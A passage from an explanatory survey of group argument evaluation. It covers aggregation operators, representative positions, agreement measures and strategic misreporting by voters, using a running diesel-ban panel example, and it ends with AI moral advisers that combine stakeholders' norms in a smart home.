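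The four methods can also return different labellings. In an example with five arguments and three members, Booth and Podlaszewski find that Prototype and Full each return one labelling, Output returns two, and Endpoint returns three. No labelling appears in all four results. They leave open which method a group should prefer.

| Method | Always complete | Independent | Compatible with everyone | Always one result |
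|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Credulous | no | no | yes | yes |
| Super-credulous | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Interval | no | yes | only if one opponent can block | yes |
| Repaired interval | yes | no | only if one opponent can block | yes |
| Prototype | yes | no | no | no |

### Could another compatible result please everyone more?

A result is Pareto optimal within a set of alternatives if no other alternative in the set is better for somebody and worse for nobody. *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)* (Awad, Caminada and colleagues, 2016) tests the three compatible operators by this standard, assuming that each member of the group likes her own labelling best and prefers results closer to it.

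Closeness can be defined by sets or by distance. With set-based preferences, a member prefers one result to another only if the arguments on which it departs from her labelling are a proper subset of those on which the other does. She therefore has no preference between a result that departs only on x and one that departs on y and z. With distance-based preferences, she counts the departures, so she prefers the first. Awad and colleagues also vary whether members count arguments or issues, and whether they treat undecided as halfway between *in* and *out*. This gives eight kinds of preference, but only the choice between sets and distances affects the results.

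| Operator | Alternatives considered | Set-based preferences | Distance-based preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | admissible labellings less or equally committed than every member's | optimal | optimal |
| Credulous | admissible labellings compatible with every member's | optimal | can fail |
| Super-credulous | complete labellings compatible with every member's | optimal | can fail |

Suppose a debate consists of three unrelated questions, each a pair of arguments that attack each other, and each of three members has a view on a different question and is undecided on the other two. The credulous operator settles all three questions, so its result differs from every member's labelling on two of them. Leaving all three undecided would differ from each labelling on only one, so members who want the fewest differences would all prefer that result.

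Awad and colleagues conclude that the sceptical operator is superior, and they show that it remains optimal even if members have different kinds of preference. But they compare its result only with less committed labellings, which leave out some of the verdicts that all the members share. When the comparison includes other labellings, members may prefer one of those. Suppose each member now has views on two of the three questions, each is undecided about a different one, and nobody disagrees. The sceptical operator leaves all three questions undecided, so its result differs from each member's view on two of them. The credulous operator settles all three and differs from each member's view on only one, and all three members prefer its result.

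The comparison does little to help the diesel panel, because the all-undecided labelling is the only compatible one and is therefore optimal by default. Under most of these preferences, members can also sometimes gain by misreporting their views, whichever of the three operators is used.

### What people think a committee should do

The case for compatibility rests partly on the claim that people want to be able to defend what their group decides. Awad and colleagues tested this claim directly in an experiment on how US residents judge committee votes.

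The researchers recruited participants through an online crowdsourcing platform in spring 2015. Each participant read six short stories about a committee of ten. In one, a government committee considers stockpiling drugs against a flu outbreak on the advice of a virologist. Journalists say that the virologist has a financial interest in the manufacturers, and the virologist's employer denies it. Participants saw how the committee had voted on the journalists' claim and the employer's denial, and then chose what it should do about the virologist's advice. The committee could accept the conclusion that followed from the majority's votes, or it could declare itself undecided and either pass the matter on or postpone it.

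Three of the six stories involved harm to an individual, such as banning a footballer for three matches. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to a vote of either 9 to 1 or 6 to 4, and to one of four versions of the task. One version had no extra information, and another repeated the consequences of the decision. In the third, participants read that every member would have to support and defend the decision, and in the fourth, they read that all members would share the blame if it proved wrong.

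Participants sided with the majority in 68% of responses when nobody stood to suffer personally and in 59% when somebody did. They did so in 58% of responses when the vote was 6 to 4. For a 9 to 1 vote, the paper's text gives 64%, which is also the overall average it reports. This looks like a mistake, since that average and the statistical analysis both imply about 70%. Participants showed a significant preference for the majority in 11 of the 16 combinations of conditions and for abstaining in none.

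Neither the duty to defend the decision nor shared blame made a significant difference. This counts against the main argument for compatibility, though not decisively, because the participants were judging other people's committees and did not have to defend anything themselves. They might feel differently about a verdict they had voted against and then had to explain to their neighbours.

The experiment also provides little evidence about particular rules. Participants saw two possible outcomes but not the procedures behind them, and many other rules would produce the same outcomes. No committee member in the stories was undecided, so the results cannot distinguish the sceptical operator from the credulous one. Awad and colleagues therefore present their findings as evidence about two principles, following the majority and contradicting nobody, rather than about complete methods.

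They suggest that participants may have weighed two kinds of discomfort. If the committee follows the majority, the m members of the minority must each defend a decision they opposed, at a cost of Dₒ. If it abstains, all N members must defend an indecision that nobody voted for, at a cost of Dᵤ each. Following the majority then costs less in total when

Dᵤ > (m / N) × Dₒ.

With a vote of 6 to 4, defending the indecision has to be more than 40% as unpleasant as defending the opposite of one's own view. On the diesel panel, where one of the three experts opposes the ban, the threshold is one third.

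## Reporting several positions and measuring agreement

The compatible operators left the diesel panel undecided on every argument, but a city that only has to report on a debate can publish several positions instead of one. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to choose these positions for online platforms such as Polis, where citizens post comments and approve those of others. Polis uses statistics to group voters with similar opinions and picks comments to represent each group, but the comments for one group may contradict one another. Bernreiter and colleagues instead pick whole preferred extensions, which are always consistent.

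### Electing a few positions

Each voter i approves a non-empty set of arguments A(i), which may contain conflicts. A position π represents her to the degree

repᵢ(π) = |π ∩ A(i)| / |A(i)|,

which is the share of her approved arguments that it contains. If the report includes several positions, only the best one for her counts. The organisers fix the number of positions, k, and choose them with a rule adapted from multiwinner voting, the branch of social choice that deals with electing committees:

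- Utilitarian maximises the sum of the voters' scores.
- Egalitarian maximises the lowest score.
- Harmonic sorts the scores from lowest to highest, gives them weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and maximises the weighted sum.
- MaxCov maximises the number of voters with a score of 1.

Bernreiter and colleagues show how the rules differ with four voters and room for one position.

| Position | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Chosen by |
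|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Utilitarian, MaxCov |
| π₂ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Harmonic |
| π₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Egalitarian |

They also try the rules on eight comments from a real discussion of Canadian electoral reform, after adding the attacks by hand. With two positions, Utilitarian and MaxCov reach an average score of 0.938 but give 0 to three voters, who approved only the comment that proportional representation divides opinion so strongly that nothing gets done. Harmonic and Egalitarian choose a pair of positions that gives every voter at least 0.5 and lowers the average by only 0.002.

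For the diesel panel, suppose each expert approves the arguments she accepts. The original attack graph has two preferred extensions.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {B, F} | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| {A, C, E, G} | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

A report with both positions fully represents Experts 1 and 3 and matches two of Expert 2's three arguments. Expert 2 agrees with {B, F} that there is no money and that the artisans have a case, but she rejects its conclusion about the ban. The other position reaches the same conclusion as she does but shares none of her reasons.

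Bernreiter and colleagues also define core-representation, which divides by the largest number of the voter's approved arguments that any single position contains. For Expert 2 this number is 2, so {B, F} now gets a perfect score from her even though it rejects the ban she supports. The definition rests on their assumption that a voter who thought about all the comments long enough would reach a position that is admissible in the shared graph. This is reasonable for somebody who clicks through a few comments on a website, but Expert 2 has thought the matter through and accepts both A and B because she ranks the environment above fairness.

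### What approvals leave out

The panel could avoid this problem by choosing among the seven conclusions that audiences can reach, which include {A, B, F}. Two positions, such as {A, B, F} and {A, C, E, G}, would then be enough for a perfect score from all three experts. But both include the ban, A, which Expert 1 rejects. She gets a score of 1 because {A, B, F} contains everything she approved and her ballot cannot record that she rejects A. In every pair with a perfect score, both positions include the ban.

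Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Satisfaction Semantics for Opinion Based Argumentation*, make this objection to approval ballots in general, since a voter who does not approve an argument may either oppose it or have no opinion. They let voters vote for or against each argument or abstain, and their rules select the best single extensions. These ballots would record Expert 1's opposition. However, Rossie and colleagues assume that every voter accepts the shared graph, so they forbid voting for two arguments when one attacks the other. This would disqualify Expert 2's ballot.

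### Which groups deserve a position

When a report presents k positions to represent n voters, a group of at least n/k voters has a plausible claim to representation if some preferred extension contains everything its members approve. Strong justified representation requires the report to include such an extension for each of these groups.

This can be impossible. Suppose four voters share two positions, and the preferred extensions are {a, c}, {a, d} and {a, e}. One voter approves a, and the others approve c, d and e respectively. The first voter forms an eligible pair with each of the others, and the three pairs need three different positions, but only two are available. The strong axiom is not well understood in ordinary committee elections either, according to *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026).

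Justified representation requires only that at least one member of each eligible group get a score of 1. MaxCov always achieves this. If its report gave nobody in an eligible group a score of 1, at most n − n/k voters would have that score. If we assign each of these voters to one position that fully represents them, some position will have fewer than n/k voters. Replacing it with the group's position would gain at least n/k voters and lose fewer than n/k, so MaxCov would have selected the resulting report instead.

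The other three rules give no such guarantee. Suppose two voters approve {a, b, c, d}, a third approves {e, f, g, h} and a fourth approves {e, i, j, k}. The preferred extensions are {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e, f, g, h} and {a, b, c, e, i, j, k}. With two positions to fill, all three rules pick the last two, which give the first two voters 3/4 each and the others 1. Replacing either position with {a, b, c, d} would raise the first two voters to 1 but lower one of the others to 1/4. The report therefore omits a coherent position that half the voters submitted.

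### Computation and simulations

Deciding whether k positions can represent everybody fully is NP-complete, even with one voter who approves one argument, because deciding whether some preferred extension contains that argument is already hard. Under core-representation, a perfect report always exists and needs at most one position per voter, but deciding whether k positions are enough is even harder. That problem is complete for Θ₂P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a logarithmic number of calls to an NP solver.

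Bernreiter and colleagues therefore also propose greedy versions of the rules, which add one position at a time. The greedy versions run in polynomial time once another program has listed the preferred extensions, but the full versions of the Utilitarian, Egalitarian and Harmonic rules do not, unless P = NP.

They tested the rules on artificial debates, using 50 frameworks with ten preferred extensions each. In each framework they drew five extensions at random as the "ground truths" of five parties and generated 20 ballots around each. A parameter Φ between 0 and 1 controlled the noise. The probability of a ballot was proportional to Φᵈ, where d is the number of arguments on the ballot from outside its party's extension. With 11 noise levels and five repetitions, this gave 2,750 cases.

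Reports with three or four positions represented the voters almost as well as reports with five, and a sixth or seventh position added little. MaxCov represented the worst-off voters poorly, and its average score fell sharply as the noise grew. At every noise level, the greedy versions averaged at least 99% of the full rule's score for Utilitarian, 96% for Harmonic and 89% for Egalitarian. They were also much faster. With 23 to 27 extensions, the full Utilitarian rule finished within 45 seconds in only one of 30 cases, while the greedy version solved all 30, taking 0.06 seconds on average.

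Bernreiter and colleagues recommend Utilitarian for most purposes, Harmonic where fairness to the worst-off matters more, and MaxCov where the organisers want justified representation. The simulations support this advice only for voters whose opinions cluster around preferred extensions of the shared graph, because the ballots were generated that way. But a population of audiences would include many people like Expert 2.

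### Degrees of agreement

Even a good set of positions doesn't show how deeply the group is divided. In *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, Fichte, Hecher and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between two extensions by counting the arguments on which they differ, as extension-based merging does. In their medical example, the positions for starting treatment X and starting treatment Y are 6 apart, but each is 4 from the position for waiting, with which it shares an argument. The two preferred extensions in the diesel debate are also 6 apart, which is the maximum for six arguments.

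Fichte and colleagues interpret small distances as near-consensus. That would be misleading for Experts 1 and 2, because the one argument on which their conclusions differ is the ban.

Kampik and Nieves (2025), in *Disagree and Commit*, allow for this by letting the group choose a topic T, the set of arguments it wants to agree on. The title refers to a management practice in which people who still disagree commit to a decision and move on. The similarity of two sets E and S is the share of the topic on which they match:

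sim(E, S) = (topic arguments in both + topic arguments in neither) / |T|.

A member's satisfaction with S, written satᵢ(S), is the similarity between S and whichever of her extensions is closest to it. The group's agreement is the best result that any subset S of the topic can achieve:

- minimum agreement = max over S of the lowest satᵢ(S)
- mean agreement = max over S of the average satᵢ(S)
- median agreement = max over S of the median satᵢ(S)

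Their value-based example has four arguments, each with its own value, and the attacks a → b, b → a, c → b and d → c. Each of three agents prefers one value to another and makes no other comparisons.

| Agent | Preference | Failed attack | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a's value over b's | b → a | {a, d} |
| 1 | b's value over a's | a → b | {b, d} |
| 2 | c's value over d's | d → c | {a, c, d} |

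If the topic is all four arguments, the set {a, d} gives the agents satisfactions of 1, 1/2 and 3/4. No other set has a higher minimum, mean or median satisfaction, so minimum agreement is 1/2 and mean and median agreement are both 3/4.

A minimum agreement of 1/2 is a weak result, since even two people who disagree about every argument in a topic of even size reach it when S sides with each of them on half the arguments. In groups of four or more, the minimum can fall below this level, although Kampik and Nieves state that it can never fall below roughly 1/2. For example, if the topic is {a, b} and four members respectively accept nothing, only a, only b, and both, then every possible S is the exact opposite of one member's view, and minimum agreement is 0.

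### Which value divides the group

To measure the impact of a value on agreement, Kampik and Nieves delete every preference that involves it and calculate

impact = agreement with the preferences − agreement without them.

A negative impact means that the value is a source of disagreement. In their example, deleting the preferences about b's value leaves Agents 0 and 1 with no preferences, so each has two preferred extensions, {a, d} and {b, d}. The set {a, d} fully satisfies both of them and gives Agent 2 a satisfaction of 3/4. Minimum agreement rises to 3/4, mean agreement to 11/12 and median agreement to 1, so the impacts are −1/4, −1/6 and −1/4.

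The same calculation for the diesel panel, with all six arguments as the topic, gives these impacts.

| Value | Minimum | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic viability | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/6 |
| Environmental responsibility | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/6 |
| Social fairness | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Infrastructure efficiency | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the preferences about the economy, or those about the environment, makes F and G attack each other for every expert. All three experts then have {A, C, E, G} among their extensions, so agreement is complete. This suggests that the panel should focus on whether the economy or the environment matters more. Expert 1 counts as satisfied because she would have two acceptable positions and the measure uses the closer one, so complete agreement does not mean that she would come to support the ban.

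The measure can also miss a value that decides the outcome. If the topic is just the ban, fairness has no impact on any of the three degrees. But if preferences about fairness are removed, B's attack on A succeeds for Expert 2 and she rejects the ban. The majority changes from two to one for the ban to two to one against it, while the amount of agreement stays the same.

### Whether agreement lasts

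People who commit to a decision will want to know whether new arguments could undo their agreement. Kampik and Nieves consider debates in which members add arguments but do not change the attacks between old ones or their preferences between old values. They prove that complete agreement survives if

- the topic stays the same;
- each member has an extension that contains the whole topic;
- no new argument succeeds in attacking anything in those extensions.

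The result requires a semantics under which an extension that no new argument attacks remains a subset of some extension of the larger framework. The preferred semantics meets this requirement because such an extension is still admissible. If the members agree on only part of the topic, their agreement on that part is also preserved under the same conditions, and the larger that part is, the less minimum agreement can fall.

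The last condition fails in the extended diesel debate. Before anyone mentions the bridges (K), the surplus (H) defeats F for all three panel members, and they all accept {A, C, E, G, H}. K then defeats H for two of them. Minimum agreement on the seven earlier arguments drops from 1 to 4/7, but all three members still agree on the ban because each has a remaining reason to support it. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for stability.

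Members can also commit to giving up conclusions less readily. In one example, three agents accept a, b and c until two self-attacking arguments, d and e, are added that attack them. Because the agents use different semantics, one still accepts a, b and c, another accepts only b and c, and the third accepts none of them. If all the agents have committed to dropping a conclusion only when they accept an attacker that some conflict-free set can defend, they all accept a, b and c again, but two of them have set aside the semantics they would normally use.

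Kampik and Nieves also ran simulations with three agents, starting from up to ten arguments and adding up to 15. Median agreement changed least and minimum agreement most, and both were less stable when the topic grew with the debate. In a separate test, the average impact of a single value never exceeded 20% of the maximum possible. Each argument had its own value in these simulations, so the figure may be too low for debates like the one about diesel, where a value can affect several arguments.

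### When the city needs one decision

A report with two positions gives the city a case for the ban and a case against it, but the city must still either ban diesel cars or allow them. If the panel sets k = 1 to get a single position, Utilitarian and Harmonic select {B, F}, contrary to the majority, which supports the ban, while Egalitarian and MaxCov each produce a tie.

The panel could instead adopt a set that achieves one of the degrees of agreement. With all six arguments as the topic, only {A, B, F} achieves the mean, and it is also the result of voting argument by argument. Both {B, F} and {A, B, F} achieve the median, so the median does not settle whether to adopt the ban. Ten sets achieve the minimum, and all of them include the ban, but {A, C, F} is the only one that an audience could hold. The measures are then aggregation rules again, and the panel has to choose among them.

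They are more helpful if the panel measures agreement on the decision and on the reasons separately.

| Similarity between | All six arguments | The ban | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts 1 and 2 | 5/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Experts 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |

Experts 2 and 3 agree fully on the ban but on nothing else. If a majority is enough, the city can go ahead without waiting for them to settle whether fairness outweighs the environment, and it can publish both of their arguments. The figures for all six arguments would have made Experts 1 and 2 look like natural allies, although they disagree about the ban, which is the only thing the city has to decide.

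An alliance like this can break if one of its two lines of reasoning fails. Suppose someone objects that electric vans cannot carry artisans' loads. This argument promotes fairness and attacks C, the proposal for subsidies. Expert 2 never accepted C, so she still supports the ban. But Expert 3 was relying on the subsidies to answer the artisans' complaint. Without them, B defeats A for her, and the majority turns against the ban.

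## Misreporting values or attacks to sway the outcome

When everyone reports honestly, Borda's rule and majority voting on attacks both reject the ban, although experts 2 and 3 want it. Expert 3 can reverse either result with one small misreport.

### One lie under several rules

Her true ranking is SF ≻ ER ≻ EV ≻ IE. Suppose she swaps the first two values, claiming to put the environment above fairness. Borda's rule awards points by position, so the swap moves one point from fairness to the environment.

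| Expert 3's ballot | EV | SF | ER | IE | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | {B, F} |
| False | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 | {A, B, F} |

The group now ranks the environment above fairness, so B's attack on A fails and the ban passes. Expert 3 loses nothing, since the result from honest reports contradicted her on all six arguments and the new one contradicts her on five. Expert 2 also gains, because the new result matches her view exactly, and only Expert 1 is worse off.

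The same lie works when the panel votes on attacks. If Expert 3 withholds her vote for B → A, only Expert 1 still supports that attack, and the majority drops it. The lie also works under Kemeny's rule and under the rule that adopts the most representative member's graph, which is now Expert 2's. The panel cannot detect the lie by checking that her graph fits a value ordering, because it fits the false one. It cannot detect the lie from her conclusions either, since her true and false graphs both lead to {A, C, E, G}.

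A lie that gives most of the panel what it wants would still mislead residents, because the city would tell them that it ranks the environment above fairness when two of its three experts believe the opposite.

Experts can also gain by exaggerating numerical grades. In the earlier example, they graded their preference for fairness over the environment at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, giving a mean of 0.47. Expert 1 could raise the mean to exactly 0.6, her true grade, by reporting 1. With the median she has no reason to exaggerate, because it is already 0.6. But Expert 3 could still pull the median below 0.5 by reporting 0.4 instead of 0.7. With the economy ranked first, this would allow the ban.

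### Why independence and monotonicity do not prevent this

Majority voting on attacks satisfies both axioms, so a member cannot get an attack accepted by voting against it, or affect its acceptance through her votes on other attacks. A member who only wants each attack decided her way therefore has no reason to lie. Expert 3's lie leaves her worse off by that standard, because the majority graph differs from her true graph on three attacks when she votes honestly and on four when she lies.

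But she cares about the ban, and an attack's effect on the ban depends on the rest of the graph. In her own graph, C defeats B, so B → A is harmless, but in the majority graph F defeats C, so B survives and B → A determines the outcome.

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, draw the corresponding distinction for groups that vote on connected propositions. Voting on the premises is strategy-proof (nobody ever gains by lying) only if the members are "reason-oriented". "Outcome-oriented" members may lie. In the contract case, Judge 2, who believes there was a contract but no breach, can clear the defendant by also denying the contract.

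Dietrich and List also find that voting on premises and voting on conclusions are strategically equivalent for outcome-oriented members. In the diesel panel, for example, Experts 2 and 3 can both leave out B → A if they care only about the ban. Nothing then attacks A in the majority graph, whatever Expert 1 reports, so the vote on attacks amounts to a direct vote on the ban.

When members vote on the arguments themselves, they may have no reason to misreport. As Awad and colleagues report, Rahwan and Tohmé showed that argument-wise plurality is strategy-proof for members whose preferences focus on a chosen set of arguments. For example, if Expert 1 cares only about the ban, she already votes against A, and none of her other votes affects it. But deciding A in isolation also lets the group accept A together with its attacker B. If the panel repairs the result on the original attack graph,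 the ban fails, which gives Expert 2 a reason to lie. If she submits Expert 3's labelling as her own, {A, C, E, G} gets a majority on every argument and no repair is needed.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the central result on strategic voting in the 1970s. It applies to rules that always pick a single winner from three or more options, each of which can win. If no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, such a rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins.

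The diesel panel produces a ranking of values, not a winner, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Also, only two outcomes matter, ban or no ban, and a simple majority vote between two options is strategy-proof. The difficulty arises because the panel derives its decision from a ranking of four values.

Lisowski connects the two settings in his 2018 thesis. He assumes that the debate has one decisive argument, such as A, and that the group acts if and only if this argument is in the grounded extension. A member is in favour if her own ranking leads to the argument's acceptance and against otherwise. She prefers any collective ranking that gives her verdict to any that does not, and is indifferent to everything else.

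Under majority voting on attacks, Expert 2 can secure the ban by claiming the ranking SF ≻ EV ≻ ER ≻ IE. The attack F → C then fails, and the group accepts {A, C, F}. She gains under Lisowski's assumption, but she would lose if she counted all the arguments, because this result differs from her view on B and C, while the honest one differs only on A.

Lisowski treats the value at the top of the collective ranking as the winner of an election. He proves that if a member can gain by lying in that election, she can also gain in some debate. Suppose the honest result puts value w first, and a lie would replace it with a value she likes better. Build a debate with one argument for each value:

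- The decisive argument promotes her favourite value.
- The argument for w attacks the decisive argument.
- The argument for each value that she prefers to w attacks the argument for w.

She accepts the decisive argument because no attack on her favourite value succeeds for her. With honest reports, w tops the group ranking, so the argument for w survives and defeats the decisive argument. If she lies, a value she prefers to w tops the ranking, and the argument for that value defeats the argument for w. The group then accepts the decisive argument.

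The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that, with three or more values, every ordering rule has at least one debate in which somebody can manipulate it, unless one member dictates the top value or some value can never come first. The theorem does not establish whether a particular panel's debate is one of those.

Letting one member dictate the top value does not prevent manipulation. Lisowski considers a rule where one member chooses the first value and Borda's rule orders the others. The scores in his example do not add up, but the diesel panel gives a working example. If Expert 1 chooses, the economy always comes first. Among the other values, fairness gets 4 points, the environment 3 and infrastructure 2, so the ban fails. With Expert 3's usual swap, the environment gets 4 and fairness 3, so the ban passes.

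The thesis extends these results to rules for defeat graphs that always return a graph that fits some strict ordering. Each such rule is exactly as manipulable as the ordering rules that reproduce its results. The theorem does not cover majority voting, because its graphs sometimes fit no strict ordering, but Expert 3's lie shows that majority voting is still manipulable.

### Lisowski's safeguards

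If members can benefit from lying, the panel can at least choose a rule that makes a useful lie hard to find. Lisowski argues that whenever strategic voting under a rule is NP-hard, so is manipulating a debate. His example is the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. His proof has a gap, since a member can sometimes get the decisive argument accepted by changing the order of lower values without improving the top one. For the single transferable vote, the gap can be closed with a simpler debate, in which the decisive argument promotes the member's favourite value and faces one unattacked objection for each other value. The group accepts the decisive argument exactly when the member's favourite value comes first, and Bartholdi and Orlin proved that finding a ballot to elect a chosen candidate under this rule is NP-hard.

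NP-hardness does not protect a debate like the one about diesel from manipulation. It describes how the work grows with the number of options, and with four values a manipulator has only 24 rankings to try.

Lisowski's other safeguard restricts the debate instead of the rule. He calls an argument guarded if a chain of arguments with the same value prevents every audience from accepting it. The printed definition has the wrong chain length, because in his illustration an unattacked A″ defeats A′, the attacker of A, and so defends A. A would instead be guarded if it faced an unanswered objection that the ban will increase pollution. The objection promotes the same value as A, the environment, so it defeats A for every audience, and no false ranking can save the ban. More generally, every rule is safe when all audiences agree on the decisive argument, but then the panel has no need to combine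 its rankings.

In *Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Audiences in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2018) also study when members can manipulate a compromise ranking and how computationally hard the problem is.

The thesis also considers a mayor who decides alone. She owns a factory for electric cars and has no preferences among the values, but the city expects a reason for the ban, so she claims to hold ER ≻ EV ≻ SF ≻ IE. To stay credible, a liar would look for a ranking close to the one people believe she holds. Lisowski proves that deciding whether a suitable ranking exists within a given distance of the believed one is NP-complete, at least when rankings may contain ties and gaps. His model of group decisions leaves out people like the mayor, because it derives each member's goal from their sincere values. He names such cases as a subject for future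 work.

### Lies about labellings, including some that help everyone

Caminada, Pigozzi and Podlaszewski (2011) found in *Manipulation in Group Argument Evaluation* that some lies benefit the whole group. Suppose a two-member council is considering three proposals for a site: a park (x), a supermarket (y) and leaving it empty (z). The park and the supermarket attack each other because only one will fit, and both attack z. One member accepts the park, the other accepts the supermarket, and both reject z.

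If both are honest, the sceptical operator leaves everything undecided, as in the earlier example where two members reject z for incompatible reasons. If the park's supporter submits her colleague's labelling instead, the group accepts the supermarket and rejects the other two proposals. She then differs from the group on two arguments instead of three, and her colleague differs on none. Caminada and colleagues call a lie benevolent if it leaves nobody worse off and makes at least one other member better off, and malicious if it makes somebody worse off.

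The credulous operator allows malicious lies. Suppose two members are discussing only the park and the supermarket. One accepts the park and the other is undecided. One verdict is enough when nobody opposes it, so the group accepts the park. If the undecided member pretends to favour the supermarket, the ballots conflict and the group stays undecided, which gives her the result she wanted and leaves her colleague worse off.

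Awad and colleagues extend the analysis to the super-credulous operator and to the eight kinds of preference described earlier. The findings are the same whether members count arguments or issues, so the eight kinds reduce to four cases.

| How a member compares results | Sceptical | Credulous and super-credulous |
|---|---|---|
| By sets, all three labels equally far apart | lies possible, always benevolent | lies possible, some malicious |
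| By sets, *undecided* halfway between *in* and *out* | strategy-proof | lies possible, some malicious |
| By distance, all three labels equally far apart | lies possible, always benevolent | lies possible, some malicious |
| By distance, *undecided* halfway | lies possible, always benevolent | lies possible, some malicious |

The sceptical operator returns only verdicts that appear on every ballot, which makes lies to it benevolent. Any verdict that a lie adds is one that all the honest members hold, and any verdict that a lie removes is a loss to everyone. Therefore, if the liar gains overall, the others gain at least as much.

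The proof of strategy-proofness applies to members who compare results by sets and treat *undecided* as halfway. Such a member considers two sets of arguments, those on which the group contradicts her and those on which only she or only the group has a verdict. She prefers a new result only if neither set gains an argument and at least one loses some. The sceptical result from honest reports never contradicts her, so a result she prefers cannot contradict her either. It would have to keep all the verdicts of the honest result and add others that she and everyone else hold. But the operator already returns the largest admissible labelling of that kind, so no such result exists.

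With distances, a contradiction counts as 2 and an abstention as 1. The park supporter's lie would then raise her distance from 3 to 4, so she would tell the truth. If the park and the supermarket both ruled out three other proposals instead of one, her distance would be 5 if she told the truth and 4 if she lied, so lying would benefit her.

Calling this "benevolent" is too generous, because the park's supporter ends up having to defend a supermarket she opposes, which the compatible operators were supposed to prevent. Under the sceptical operator, no expert on the diesel panel can gain by lying, because no single false ballot can produce a verdict that the expert who cast it likes.

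### What a manipulator has to know

Caminada and colleagues assume that a liar knows the other members' positions. This knowledge matters under Borda's rule, because Expert 3's lie can backfire. The panel of eleven described earlier accepted the ban because fairness led the economy by one point. Four members ranked these values as Expert 3 does. If two of them told her lie, the economy would have 12 points, fairness 11 and the environment 10, and the ban they all wanted would fail. If three told it, the environment would overtake fairness and the ban would pass.

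Other members can lie in response. If Expert 1 expects Expert 3 to lie, she can claim to rank fairness first, the economy second and the environment last. The economy and fairness then tie at 6 points, ahead of the environment with 5, and the ban fails if the tie-break favours the economy.

Secret, simultaneous ballots make such calculations harder, and so does a large panel, because one member can change the gap between two of four values by at most six Borda points. Majority voting on attacks offers less protection, because Expert 3 can withhold B → A without knowing how anyone else will vote. A attacks nothing, so removing an attack on A can only help A.

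A panel could collect its members' value rankings before anyone presents an argument, when members cannot yet tell which comparisons will matter. This would remove much of the temptation to misreport values, but people could still dispute which value each argument promotes. For example, once the rankings are known, a supporter of the ban could try to persuade the panel that cleaner air is an economic benefit.

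## What these methods offer an AI system that acts for a group

An AI system that serves a household or a hospital ward often has to act before anyone can convene a panel. Its designers must collect people's views in advance and give it a method for combining them. Several research groups have used argumentation frameworks for this. Their systems differ in what they combine, and none merges its users' value rankings the way the diesel panel could.

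### Jiminy and the smart home

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) presents a design for a moral adviser named after Pinocchio's companion. In its example, a smart home that checks its air for dangers such as carbon monoxide detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. The system can alert the parents, alert both the parents and the police, or do nothing.

The family, the manufacturer and the legal system have each supplied norms beforehand, and most norms carry values. From these norms and the sensor readings, the program builds five arguments:

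- Parents: we should handle this ourselves, without the police. (health, responsibility, autonomy)
- Law: the behaviour is illegal, so the police should know. (health, legality)
- Manufacturer: we should not report our customers to the police. (good service, privacy)
- Child: if the use is medical, nobody should infer that it is illegal.
- Sensors: the use is recreational.

The sensor argument defeats the child's. The conflict between the law's argument and those of the parents and the manufacturer then remains unresolved, which leaves two preferred extensions, one for calling the police and one against.

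To choose between the two extensions, the program compares the values behind each, using a single ordering that somebody has given it: legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good service and health. Liao and colleagues offer two ways to compare sets of values. With a complete ordering, their "democratic" principle amounts to comparing the highest value on each side. Legality supports calling the police, so the home calls them. Their "elitist" principle compares the lowest values. Health ranks last and is behind both extensions, so they tie and the program cannot choose.

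Under the democratic principle, a stakeholder can improve its chances of winning by attaching more values to its norms. Of the 720 possible orderings of the six values, legality comes first in 120. One of the four values cited only by the parents or the manufacturer comes first in 480, and the other 120 give a tie.

The methods for combining audiences could supply the given ordering. Liao and colleagues expect it to come from a certification authority or, for systems that can do little harm, from the user. They leave open how stakeholders might settle it among themselves, and suggest using social choice theory to study whether the process is fair. Borda's rule could supply an ordering, but that ordering can lead to a decision that most of the stakeholders' own rankings oppose, as happened when the diesel panel lost its ban. Suppose the family ranks autonomy first and legality second, the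 manufacturer ranks privacy first and legality second, and the law ranks legality first. Legality gets 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 points, and no other value can get more than 12. So legality ranks first and the home calls the police, although under two of the three stakeholders' own rankings it would not.

### From pooled arguments to rules of precedence

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, dropped the fixed ordering of values, because stakeholders may never agree on one. They also reject majority rule for moral questions. If the stakeholders' recommendations conflict, their adviser goes through up to three steps:

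1. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one framework and works out which attack which.
2. If a dilemma remains, it combines the norms themselves, so that a single argument can draw on norms from several stakeholders.
3. If that fails too, it applies rules that give one stakeholder precedence over another in particular circumstances.

In the smart home, the first step produces a deadlock over whether to call the police. The second step might reduce the disagreement, because the manufacturer's privacy norm makes an exception for reports that the law requires. Combining that norm with the legal norm could lead the manufacturer to support calling the police, but the parents would still object. The system would not call the police under a rule that gives families precedence when a minor commits an offence at home, but it would under a rule that favours the law.

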